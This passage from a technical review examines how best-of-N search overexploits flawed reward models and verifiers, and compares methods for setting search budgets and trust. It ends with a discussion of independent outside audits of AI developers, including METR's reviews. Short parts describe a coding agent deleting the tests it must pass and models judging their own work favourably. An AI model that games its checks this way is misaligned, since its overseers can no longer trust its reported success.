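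Huang and colleagues recommend making N as large as the computing budget allows and tuning only β. They tested this by generating about 20,000 responses to each question and comparing best-of-N at N = 8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at its best β. The table shows the percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single response, with Mistral-7B as the generator.

| Evaluator and parameters | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
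|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| Armo-RM, 8 billion | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the weakest evaluator, best-of-N made the generator's results worse, while pessimism produced a small gain. With the strongest evaluator on GSM8K, pessimism scored more than 10 points below best-of-N, a difference several times the standard error. Huang and colleagues also examined one GSM8K question using responses from a different generator, and Armo-RM scored at least one correct response higher than every wrong one. With enough candidates, best-of-N would therefore find a correct answer to that question, so pessimism had no benefit.

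The comparison favours pessimism in one respect, because the researchers tuned β but left N at 8,192. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to the tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N does well. They expect a larger difference for finer judgements, such as whether a whole proof is correct. So far, the experiments show that a separate trust setting limits the harm from choosing too large an N, but not that it performs better than a well-chosen N.

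### Penalizing unfamiliar answers individually

InferenceTimePessimism gives two responses with the same score the same weight, even if one resembles thousands of others and the other is a kind of text absent from the evaluator's training data. Yu and colleagues argued in April 2026 that this makes the method too conservative, since it suppresses good responses that are slightly unusual along with those that exploit the evaluator. Their penalty, *caution*, has a weight λ and lowers each response's score separately, much as MOPO's penalty does for actions in a world model.

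The name is a play on *curiosity*, a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching situations that a second network predicts badly. Yu and colleagues use the same prediction error as a warning. They train their second network only on the generator's own responses to practice questions, so training requires no answer key. Running this network on a response takes about as much computing as running the evaluator.

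The figures below are the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution outperformed plain best-of-N even at the best choice of N, which InferenceTimePessimism mostly did not do. Its peak accuracy was 3.3 points higher, so tuning N could not have replaced it. With a fixed λ, accuracy still fell by 1.5 points between the peak and N = 512. The accompanying theorem proves an advantage over best-of-N that grows with N, but it assumes that quality is a linear function of a response's features.

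On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked best without the reward model. A system that uses only the penalty returns the most typical response without judging whether it is good. Its better results suggest that the reward model's scores were harmful on these benchmarks at the tested weight. The second network had trained only on GSM8K questions, so its measure of typicality carried over to other subjects better than the reward model's measure of quality.

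A typical answer isn't necessarily correct. In the two examples that Yu and colleagues analyse, the penalty promoted an answer in the required format and demoted one that ignored it. Part of the gain may therefore come from recognizing the format, which an ordinary program could check.

A larger second network reproduced the reward model's features more accurately than a lightweight one, with an error of 0.127 versus 0.242, but final accuracy was lower, at 80.2 percent versus 82.2. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger network also predicts unfamiliar responses well, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. A version that predicted the output of a random network, as curiosity methods usually do, reached at most 74.9 percent at N = 512 for any λ, compared with 81.0 for the main design.

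These results all come from small models. The generator has 3 billion parameters and the main reward model, OASST, has 1.4 billion. Huang and colleagues also found that best-of-N failed with OASST as the evaluator, while a penalty had much less to correct with stronger evaluators. Caution could therefore help much less with a strong reward model.

### Adapting trust to each prompt

A single λ or β for all prompts is a compromise, because the evaluator may deserve more trust on some prompts than on others. In *Best-of-Tails* (March 2026), Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed setting trust separately for each prompt, based on how the candidates' scores are distributed near the top. The method doesn't require knowing any candidate's true quality.

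It first rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and sorts them. It then takes the K highest and measures how much closer they come to 1 than the next one down:

κ = average of log((1 − next score) / (1 − top score))

This is the *Hill estimator*, a standard tool for studying extreme values. Suppose K = 2 and the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their distances from 1 are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so κ is the average of log 4 and log 2, or 1.04. If the three highest scores are 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60, κ is only 0.04.

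Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail. The term usually refers to rare but enormous values, but here it means that many responses score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues argue that with a heavy tail, following the top scores mostly leads to errors, so the system should be cautious. With a light tail, high scores are rare, and the system has to favour them strongly to benefit from them at all.

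The method converts κ into a number α between 1 and 2:

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a fixed reference value, such as the median κ across prompts. Each candidate then gets the weight

(1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

and the system picks a candidate at random according to these weights. Here λ is a temperature again, so a smaller λ means more trust. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(score/λ), which is soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it is a straight line in the score, as in InferenceTimePessimism.

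With κ₀ = 0.1, the two example prompts get α = 1.91 and α = 1.28. Under soft best-of-n with λ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5. With the same λ, it is 4 times as likely at α = 1.28 and 1.7 times as likely at α = 1.91.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three generators, the four reward models that Huang and colleagues had used, and up to 1,024 candidates per question. In the examples they present from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, best-of-N and soft best-of-n eventually lost accuracy as their scores kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism and also avoided the decline. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended requests, where they used a separate reward model in place of human judgement. Estimates of κ varied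 widely across 500 AlpacaFarm prompts, which supports the case against using one setting for all prompts.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to InferenceTimePessimism. Hsu and colleagues give a formula for it that makes a candidate's weight proportional to its score and omits the cutoff t. For the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, that formula never gives the top response more than 45 percent of the probability, whatever the trust setting. With the cutoff, the top response gets 75 percent at β = 0.2 and all of it at β = 0.1. If the experiments used the formula without the cutoff, the formula caused part of the early levelling-off.

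A more basic problem is that the shape of the score distribution doesn't show whether the scores are right. A question with many excellent answers can produce the same scores as one where many bad answers exploit the same flaw in the evaluator, and Best-of-Tails would treat the two alike. The argument for caution with heavy tails takes the average error as given and concerns how much selection magnifies it, so it can't be used to identify a prompt where the error is unusually large.

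The method also makes trust depend slightly on search effort again, because it estimates κ from the candidates themselves. The estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates, according to Hsu and colleagues, so a system with a small budget would vary its trust partly at random. The estimate can also be wrong at any budget if the scores form several separate clusters. Although α adjusts automatically, the designer still has to choose λ, κ₀ and K, and Hsu and colleagues note that κ₀ and K need validation.

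## Setting the search budget from measured evaluator error, 2025 to 2026

A designer can also leave the trust setting unchanged, keep plain best-of-N and choose N from data. This requires a labelled pool, a set of questions with many scored answers whose true quality the designer knows. The designer can use the pool to measure how good the highest-scoring answers really are and find the N at which more candidates stop helping.

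### The winner's rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a formula that Khalaf and colleagues had also used. Give each possible answer to a question a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of answers that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. As in the derivation of the KL formula for best-of-N, the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), so the expected true quality of the output is

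V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The evaluator's errors affect only Q, and N affects only how much each rank counts. At N = 64, the chance that the selected answer comes from the top 1 percent of scores is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47 percent. An evaluator that ranks 99 percent of answers well can therefore still select a bad answer about half the time. Reward model benchmarks usually report accuracy averaged over all kinds of answers, so errors in the top 1 percent hardly change the result.

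Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them without changing that order does not affect the estimate of V(N). A single labelled pool is also enough to estimate V(N) for every N up to the pool's size.

An extra candidate changes the output only if it outscores the current winner. It moves the winner above rank u if the first N candidates all lie below u and the new one lies above it, which happens with probability u^N(1 − u). This probability is highest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of going from 99 to 100 candidates depends mostly on Q around the 99th percentile. A fault starts to matter at about three candidates if it begins at the 75th percentile, and at about a thousand if it begins at the 99.9th.

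### When quality has a single peak

The theorem that true quality has at most one turning point needs an extra condition. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true quality, but the following counterexample has two turning points. Suppose answers are right if they rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and wrong otherwise. The share of right outputs is then 40 percent at N = 1, 61 percent at N = 3, 5 percent at N = 45 and 63 percent at N = 1,000. The proof fails where it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N.

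Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) has no more turning points than Q(u). If quality rises with rank up to some point and then falls, V(N) has at most one peak, so a designer can safely stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't help. In the counterexample this rule would stop at N = 3 and miss the later rise, which passes 99 percent at N = 5,000. Averaging over questions can also create several turning points, such as when quality peaks at a low rank on easy questions and at a high rank on hard ones.

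### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune, the program by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak from pairs of scores and true qualities. It converts the scores to ranks, then solves for the N at which the slope of V(N) is zero:

∫ Q(u) · (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

For best-of-N, HedgeTune rounds the solution to a whole number. In the earlier example, 20 percent of answers were correct and one in 1,000 was worthless but had the top score. V(N) is then 0.999^N − 0.799^N, and its slope is zero at N = 24.2, so HedgeTune would choose 24 candidates. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the λ at which true quality and rank are uncorrelated among the outputs. A zero slope can also mark a minimum, so the designer should plot V(N) before trusting the answer.

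Best-of-Poisson draws its random number of candidates from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adds one, so that there is always a candidate. The winner ranks below u only if all the candidates do, which has probability u · e^(−μ(1−u)). The corresponding density is

(1 + μu) · e^(μ(u−1))

Apart from the first factor, this grows exponentially with rank, as the solution of the KL-penalized problem does when scores are evenly distributed, which is why the two distributions are so close. A designer can also adjust μ more finely than N, because μ need not be a whole number.

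Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods with reward models of only 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Each model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and a larger reward model's scores were treated as the true quality. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning any one of N, μ or λ avoided the decline. But the result relies on labels for the answers, and in practice the larger model that supplies them may be wrong too.

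### What different errors do to the top scores

An extremely high score can come from a good answer or a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of all answers are right, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. Each score is the answer's quality plus an independent error. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 if the answer is right and 10 if it is wrong.

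The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right, for three error distributions with a scale of 1. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has much longer tails than either.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
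| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, each additional point of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last, so an extreme score almost guarantees a right answer. With Laplace errors, the factor is the same for each point, so increasing the score beyond 1 adds no information. With Student's t errors, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so an extreme score gives almost no information about the answer.

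Gui and colleagues prove that as search increases, quality never falls with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the average of a random draw with heavy-tailed errors. In the example with Student's t errors, the best N is 11 whether the scale of the errors is 1 or 3. With five degrees of freedom, which makes the tails slightly lighter, the best N is between 22 and 24. The kind of error therefore largely determines the best N, while the size of the errors mainly affects the quality reached at that N.

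In simulations with budgets up to 512, a more accurate evaluator delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tails tested, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss between the peak and N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With lighter tails (30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at 512, although the theory predicts an eventual fall.

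All this assumes that errors are equally large for right and wrong answers. If they are larger for wrong ones, best-of-N can do worse than picking an answer at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. The evaluator still ranks a right answer above a wrong one 67 percent of the time. But about one answer in 83 scores above 4, and only 6 percent of those are right, even though half of all answers are. As N grows, the probability that best-of-N picks a wrong answer approaches 100 percent.

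Such an evaluator can pass an ordinary accuracy test. In one such simulation by Gui and colleagues, the evaluator ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly, but quality fell once there were more than 32 candidates.

### Tests on public answers

Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in 13 published reward models. They used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per question from four generators, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The questions come from five benchmarks covering mathematics (MATH), science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), instruction following (IFEval) and Python programming (MBPP+).

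The researchers computed the *tail excess* for each of the 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark. The tail excess is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all 32, so a negative value means that the top-scoring answers are less accurate than average. It was negative in six combinations, all in programming.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, in points | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and 32, in points |
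|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The researchers tested so many combinations that the losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B could be due to chance. Eurus-7B is the only clear case of quality rising and then falling. For the models with a best N of 1, selecting from two or more candidates lowered quality.

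None of the six reward models ranked pairs of programs much better than chance, so an ordinary accuracy test would also have detected the problem. The theory allows faults to be hidden in the top 1 percent, but these were not. Wrong programs with top scores were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include a description of what the function does. This suggests that the reward models favoured programs that looked polished, but the researchers note that it doesn't establish the cause.

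In a larger test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, and four reward models scored them. Accuracy never clearly declined when the reward models received both the question and the answer. When the reward model Tulu-3 received only the answers to MATH problems, accuracy peaked at N = 4 answers and had fallen 6 points by N = 256.

Removing the question also changed the input from the conversation layout that Tulu-3 expects. When the researchers kept the layout and replaced the question with a placeholder, the clear decline disappeared, so the missing question was probably not the main reason for it. A designer should therefore test the evaluator with exactly the input format that the finished system will use.

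### Choosing a cap on half the data

A budget chosen on a set of questions will look better on those questions than on new ones, because the choice also benefits from luck. Gui and colleagues guard against this optimizer's curse by separating the choice from the check:

1. Split the questions into two halves with the same mix of generators.
2. Measure the tail excess on one half. If it isn't negative, keep N = 32.
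3. If it is negative, choose the N with the highest accuracy on that half.
4. Compare this cap with N = 32 on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Across all 65 combinations, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points. The average is small because most combinations needed no cap. In the six with a negative tail excess, the gain was 9.2 points.

The researchers also tried limiting trust while keeping all 32 candidates. They applied soft best-of-n to the ranks and tuned λ on the same half of the data. This also gained 9.2 points in the six combinations and 0.7 points overall, so the data don't show that either method is better. The cap has the practical advantage of requiring fewer candidates.

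Tail excess was slightly better than pairwise accuracy at predicting where a cap would help, but the difference was within the margin of error. The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without labels, predicted this worse than guessing. This is a reason for caution about methods such as Best-of-Tails, which set trust from the shape of the scores alone, though the researchers couldn't test Best-of-Tails itself because the public scores lack a known maximum.

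### Larger budgets remain untested

Testing an evaluator on 32 answers per question gives little evidence of what happens with 1,000. Suppose one answer in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and gets the highest possible score. With 32 candidates, this changes accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points, which is too little for any realistic test to detect, but with 100,000 candidates the evaluator would usually select such an answer.

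Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve V(N) measured up to some pool size, another curve is almost identical up to that size but later returns to the average of a random draw. Measurements from a finite pool therefore cannot guarantee results at a larger budget, however many questions the pool contains. They advise designers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the pool. The same limit applies to their own finding that failures are rare, which holds for up to 32 candidates on four of the five benchmarks.

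### Two results about normal errors

When evaluator errors are normally distributed, adding candidates never lowers quality according to Gui and colleagues, but the formula of Dalal and colleagues gives a limit beyond which more search is expected to do harm. Both assume independent errors of equal size, but they make different assumptions about the candidates. Dalal and colleagues assume that exactly one candidate is right, however large the pool, so every additional one is wrong. Gui and colleagues draw every candidate from the same generator, so the expected share of right ones stays constant.

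If the quality gap between right and wrong candidates again equals the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors, the limit is 2.6 candidates.

| Candidates | Exactly one is right: chance that it wins | Exactly one is right: chance that a random pick is right | Each is right with probability ¼: chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 25% | 45% |
| 16 | 26% | 6% | 64% |
| 64 | 11% | 1.6% | 77% |
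| 256 | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |

When only one candidate is right, the share of right candidates falls as the pool grows, and the evaluator only partly makes up for this. Success keeps rising far beyond the supposed limit if that share stays constant. The results are therefore compatible, but the constant-share setup better describes a system that draws more samples from the same generator.

The assumption that only one candidate is right could fit a system that merges identical answers, when the question has only one correct answer. Once the system has found that answer, any new one it adds must be wrong. Dalal and colleagues are right to call their assumption the hardest case for search and to describe the limit as a lower bound on the safe beam width. But their stronger claim, that wider search is expected to make results worse, doesn't hold in general.

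The paper also links its limit to the best-of-N declines that Gao and colleagues measured. But best-of-N draws its candidates independently, so normally distributed errors of equal size can't produce those declines. The losses in beam search with perplexity are harder to judge, because beam search makes many selections in a row and the theorem covers only one selection.

A designer with labelled questions can estimate the ratio in the formula from how far apart the scores of right and wrong candidates are. Plotting V(N) requires the same labels but doesn't assume normally distributed errors, so it is the safer way to choose a budget.

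### Measuring again when the generator changes

Eurus-7B's top scores were a good sign for programs by Llama-3-8B, where its tail excess was +13.0 points, but a bad sign for programs by Claude 3 Haiku, where it was −12.7 points. A search budget set from measurements on one generator's programs may therefore be wrong for another's.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied this with verifiers that accept or reject an answer, such as test suites and language model judges. Let a be the chance that a candidate is both right and accepted, and s the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. If the system returns a random accepted candidate, its chance of success is

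(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The chance of success is the share of accepted candidates that are right, multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. Suppose 30 percent of candidates are right, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Success is then 27 percent with one candidate, 64 percent with four and 79 percent with 16, and no amount of search raises it above 79.4 percent.

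This ceiling depends on how often wrong answers pass, and wrong answers from stronger generators pass more often. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Iyengar compared the original tests with a much more thorough set. The original tests accepted 1.5 percent of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31 percent of GPT-4o's. Across 17 generators, this rate closely tracked the generator's accuracy.

Suppose a new generator is right 80 percent of the time and the tests accept all of its right programs. A designer who assumes the tests still accept 1.5 percent of wrong programs expects 0.4 percent of accepted programs to be wrong. If the tests actually accept 31 percent of wrong programs, 7 percent of accepted programs are wrong.

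Reward models have the same problem but allow a simple correction. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then adjusted the passing score for each Llama model so that 90 percent of its right answers passed. After that, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. A test suite has no passing score to adjust, so its designer has to write better tests.

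Iyengar's planning program, SPLIT, estimates these rates from a small labelled sample, called a *pilot*. It uses them to choose the generators, the number of candidates, the number of judge calls and the passing score. On new tasks, its success rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule it was compared with, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

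The passing score is a trust setting that the designer can change without changing the number of candidates, N, but its best value depends on N. On SWE-bench Verified, where AI agents fix problems in real software, a verifier estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With one attempt per problem, rejecting fixes rated below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the system discarded correct fixes and had no others to use. SPLIT did not use the verifier when there was one attempt, set a low passing score for two attempts, and set a higher one for four or more.

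A pilot is informative only if it resembles the system in use. When Iyengar calibrated on the 16 oldest of 175 software agents, the forecasts for newer agents were far too low. Forecasts beyond the pilot were also less accurate than simple curve fitting when the system picked the highest score. SPLIT could still often choose well because an error that affects all options equally doesn't change which one is best.

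### Judges with the same blind spots

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces verifier error when a wrong answer is likely to fool only a minority of them, and increases it when the answer is likely to fool most of them. Suppose nine judges vote independently. A wrong answer that has a 30 percent chance of fooling each judge passes the vote 10 percent of the time, but one with a 75 percent chance passes 95 percent of the time.

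Iyengar examined eight language model judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. The ceiling rises only if acceptance grows by a larger factor for right answers than for wrong ones. It grew by about 3 percent for right answers and about 5 percent for wrong ones, and overall success barely changed.

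On GPQA, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 percent more right ones. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. Forecasting this gain accurately required separate error rates for each question. Using a single average for each kind of error gave a forecast of 10.0 points at 64 candidates, because an average doesn't reflect how differently judges behave on easy and hard questions. Using the rates for individual questions gave a forecast of 4.6 points.

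The better evaluator also differed between the two benchmarks. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers reached 86 to 93 percent on MATH-500, compared with about 81 percent for the judges. On GPQA, the same method reached about 43 percent, which was lower than the score from a single judge call.

Designers can also use labelled answers to decide how much weight to give each evaluator. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a system that combines a generator's probabilities with the scores of several reward models and tunes the weights on a small labelled set. Translation researchers began tuning weights in a similar way in 2003. The system's results improved steadily with more samples and beat best-of-N with various reward models. Correlation between the evaluators' errors was again a key factor.

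## Who sets the two settings and who audits them

Methods for choosing a search budget from measured errors assume that one designer sets the budget, owns the evaluator and has the labels to test it. In commercial AI systems, several parties divide these jobs. The user often decides how hard the system searches, and the developer decides what earns a high score.

### What users and developers control

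In December 2024 OpenAI added a *reasoning effort* setting to its API to control how much a model reasons before it answers. Two months later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let users cap the number of tokens used for this reasoning. Users can also limit output length, ask for several answers, or send the same request again.

A user who raises the reasoning effort makes the model search harder against an evaluator that the developer trained, but sees no scores. The model tries approaches, judges them and drops some, all within one long text. It learned this judgement in training, for which the developer chose the reward models, the graders and the weight of any KL penalty.

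Developers leave some trust settings to customers and users. In May 2025 OpenAI let customers train its o4-mini model against graders they wrote themselves. In coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, users choose which actions the agent may take without asking. A programmer who tells an agent to keep working until the tests pass has often written those tests.

| Setting | What it affects | Who usually sets it |
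|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort and token limit | Search effort | User |
| Number of attempts | Search effort | User, within the developer's limits |
| Length of training | Search effort | Developer |
| Reward models, graders and KL penalty | Evaluator and trust | Developer |
| Tests for a program | Evaluator | User |
| Actions that need approval | Trust | User or employer |

### What goes wrong

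A user can exceed a tested search budget without the developer noticing. Suppose a service returns each answer with its score, and the developer has tested the evaluator on 25 candidates and capped each request at 25. A user who sends the same request 40 times and keeps the highest-scoring answer searches 1,000 candidates. If one candidate in 5,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and gets the top score, the chance of keeping such an answer rises from 0.5 to 18 percent. The developer sees only 40 ordinary requests. To prevent this, the developer would have to count attempts per task or test the evaluator again at 1,000 candidates.

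If one party sets both search and trust, it can make a weak system look successful. Suppose 1 percent of a generator's answers are right, and the evaluator accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. One attempt has an 11 percent chance of producing an accepted answer, and 50 attempts have a more than 99 percent chance of producing at least one. Either way, only 8 percent of accepted answers are right. A team that reports acceptance as success would seem to have solved the problem. Lowering the passing score would have a similar effect. Someone outside the team can expose this by checking a sample of accepted answers against the true objective.

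The worst case is a generator that can alter its own evaluator. If a coding agent can edit the tests it has to pass, deleting a test may be easier than fixing the program. More search then makes the agent more likely to discover this.

### Models that prefer their own work

Using a language model as the judge doesn't make an evaluation independent, especially when the same model wrote the answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch graded the results by hand, so this preference did not affect the scores.

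An earlier experiment gives a possible reason. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models rated their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries more reliably, this preference became stronger.

The harm from a model's bias toward its own writing depends on what the model compares. If it adds 1.5 points to everything it wrote, the ranking of its own drafts stays the same. But suppose its best draft deserves 7 points and a person's report deserves 8. The draft then gets 8.5 points, which puts it ahead of the report and above a passing score of 8. If the bonus is larger for drafts in the model's most typical style, it also distorts the ranking of the model's own drafts, and a longer list will contain more drafts that get the larger bonus.

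Having a model check its own answers can still be useful when the answers are easy to check, as in the web search experiments of Zeng and colleagues. Using a judge from another developer removes the model's preference for its own work, but not any other errors the two models share. Researchers in *AI control* apply the same separation to whole systems by having a more trusted overseer check a capable but less trusted model.

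### The banking precedent

Banks faced this problem with the staff who build their statistical models, which estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. These staff often benefit when the bank approves their model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that banks should generally have a model validated by people who neither built nor use it and have no stake in whether it passes. These reviewers need an incentive to find faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to get them fixed.

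The guidance also told banks to verify any extension of a model beyond its original scope. By analogy, raising the search budget extends an evaluator's scope. A reward model tested on picking the best of 32 answers is used beyond its tested scope when it picks the best of 10,000, even if its parameters are unchanged.

A 2012 loss at JPMorgan shows why risk models need reviewers, and that reviewers who are separate from the builders can still have too little influence. The bank's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. Earlier that year it had adopted a new risk model, built within the office, that roughly halved its measured risk. One spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the modeller had intended, which halved the result. A separate review group had approved the model, and the bank's own investigation found some evidence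 that the group had hurried under pressure and overlooked flaws.

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which many bankers know as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's name for it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists SR 11-7 among the documents the agencies withdrew. The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

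The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring, and roles and responsibilities. But according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says, slightly more narrowly, that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

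The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. They plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems. Even without this exclusion, the guidance would cover only some evaluators, because its definition of a model leaves out rule-based software with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory, such as an ordinary test suite. Banking therefore offers AI developers a well-developed argument for independent validation, but no current US rule that they could adopt unchanged.

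### Cost, delay and weaker knowledge

Independent validation is expensive, and the bank regulators accept that it isn't always worth the cost. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks don't have to validate their models every year. A small company that reranks product descriptions with a reward model could also argue that independent validation isn't worth the cost, because its mistakes do little harm and it could find most of them by checking a labelled sample.

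Outside review can also take months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, and its review of the August report in November. A developer that waited three months for every change to an evaluator could hardly train models. It would be more practical for outside reviewers to review the procedure for changing evaluators and let the developer make routine changes under it.

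The most serious objection is that outsiders know less about the system. The 2011 bank guidance lets a model's developers and users do some of the validation, since they may be the best people to do it, but requires an independent party to review their work and add its own tests. This compromise suits AI evaluators well because the team that trained a reward model knows which data the model lacked, and an outsider can test whether those gaps matter at the search budget in use.

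An outside reviewer can find flaws in a developer's evidence and add its own, as METR did in May. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR criticized its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

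### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team of six outside reviewers from METR much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

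METR publishes its results and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR resembles a bank examiner more in its access than in its authority. Bank examiners act for a government agency that can order changes, while Anthropic takes part voluntarily. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR's findings are also public, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

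Redactions can leave readers with conclusions they can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was allowed to say this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

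In a second document published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. This kind of disagreement is the strongest argument for outside review. A developer that both sets a threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it can delay the consequences without breaking any rule, even when acting in good faith.

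### OpenAI's embedded assessors

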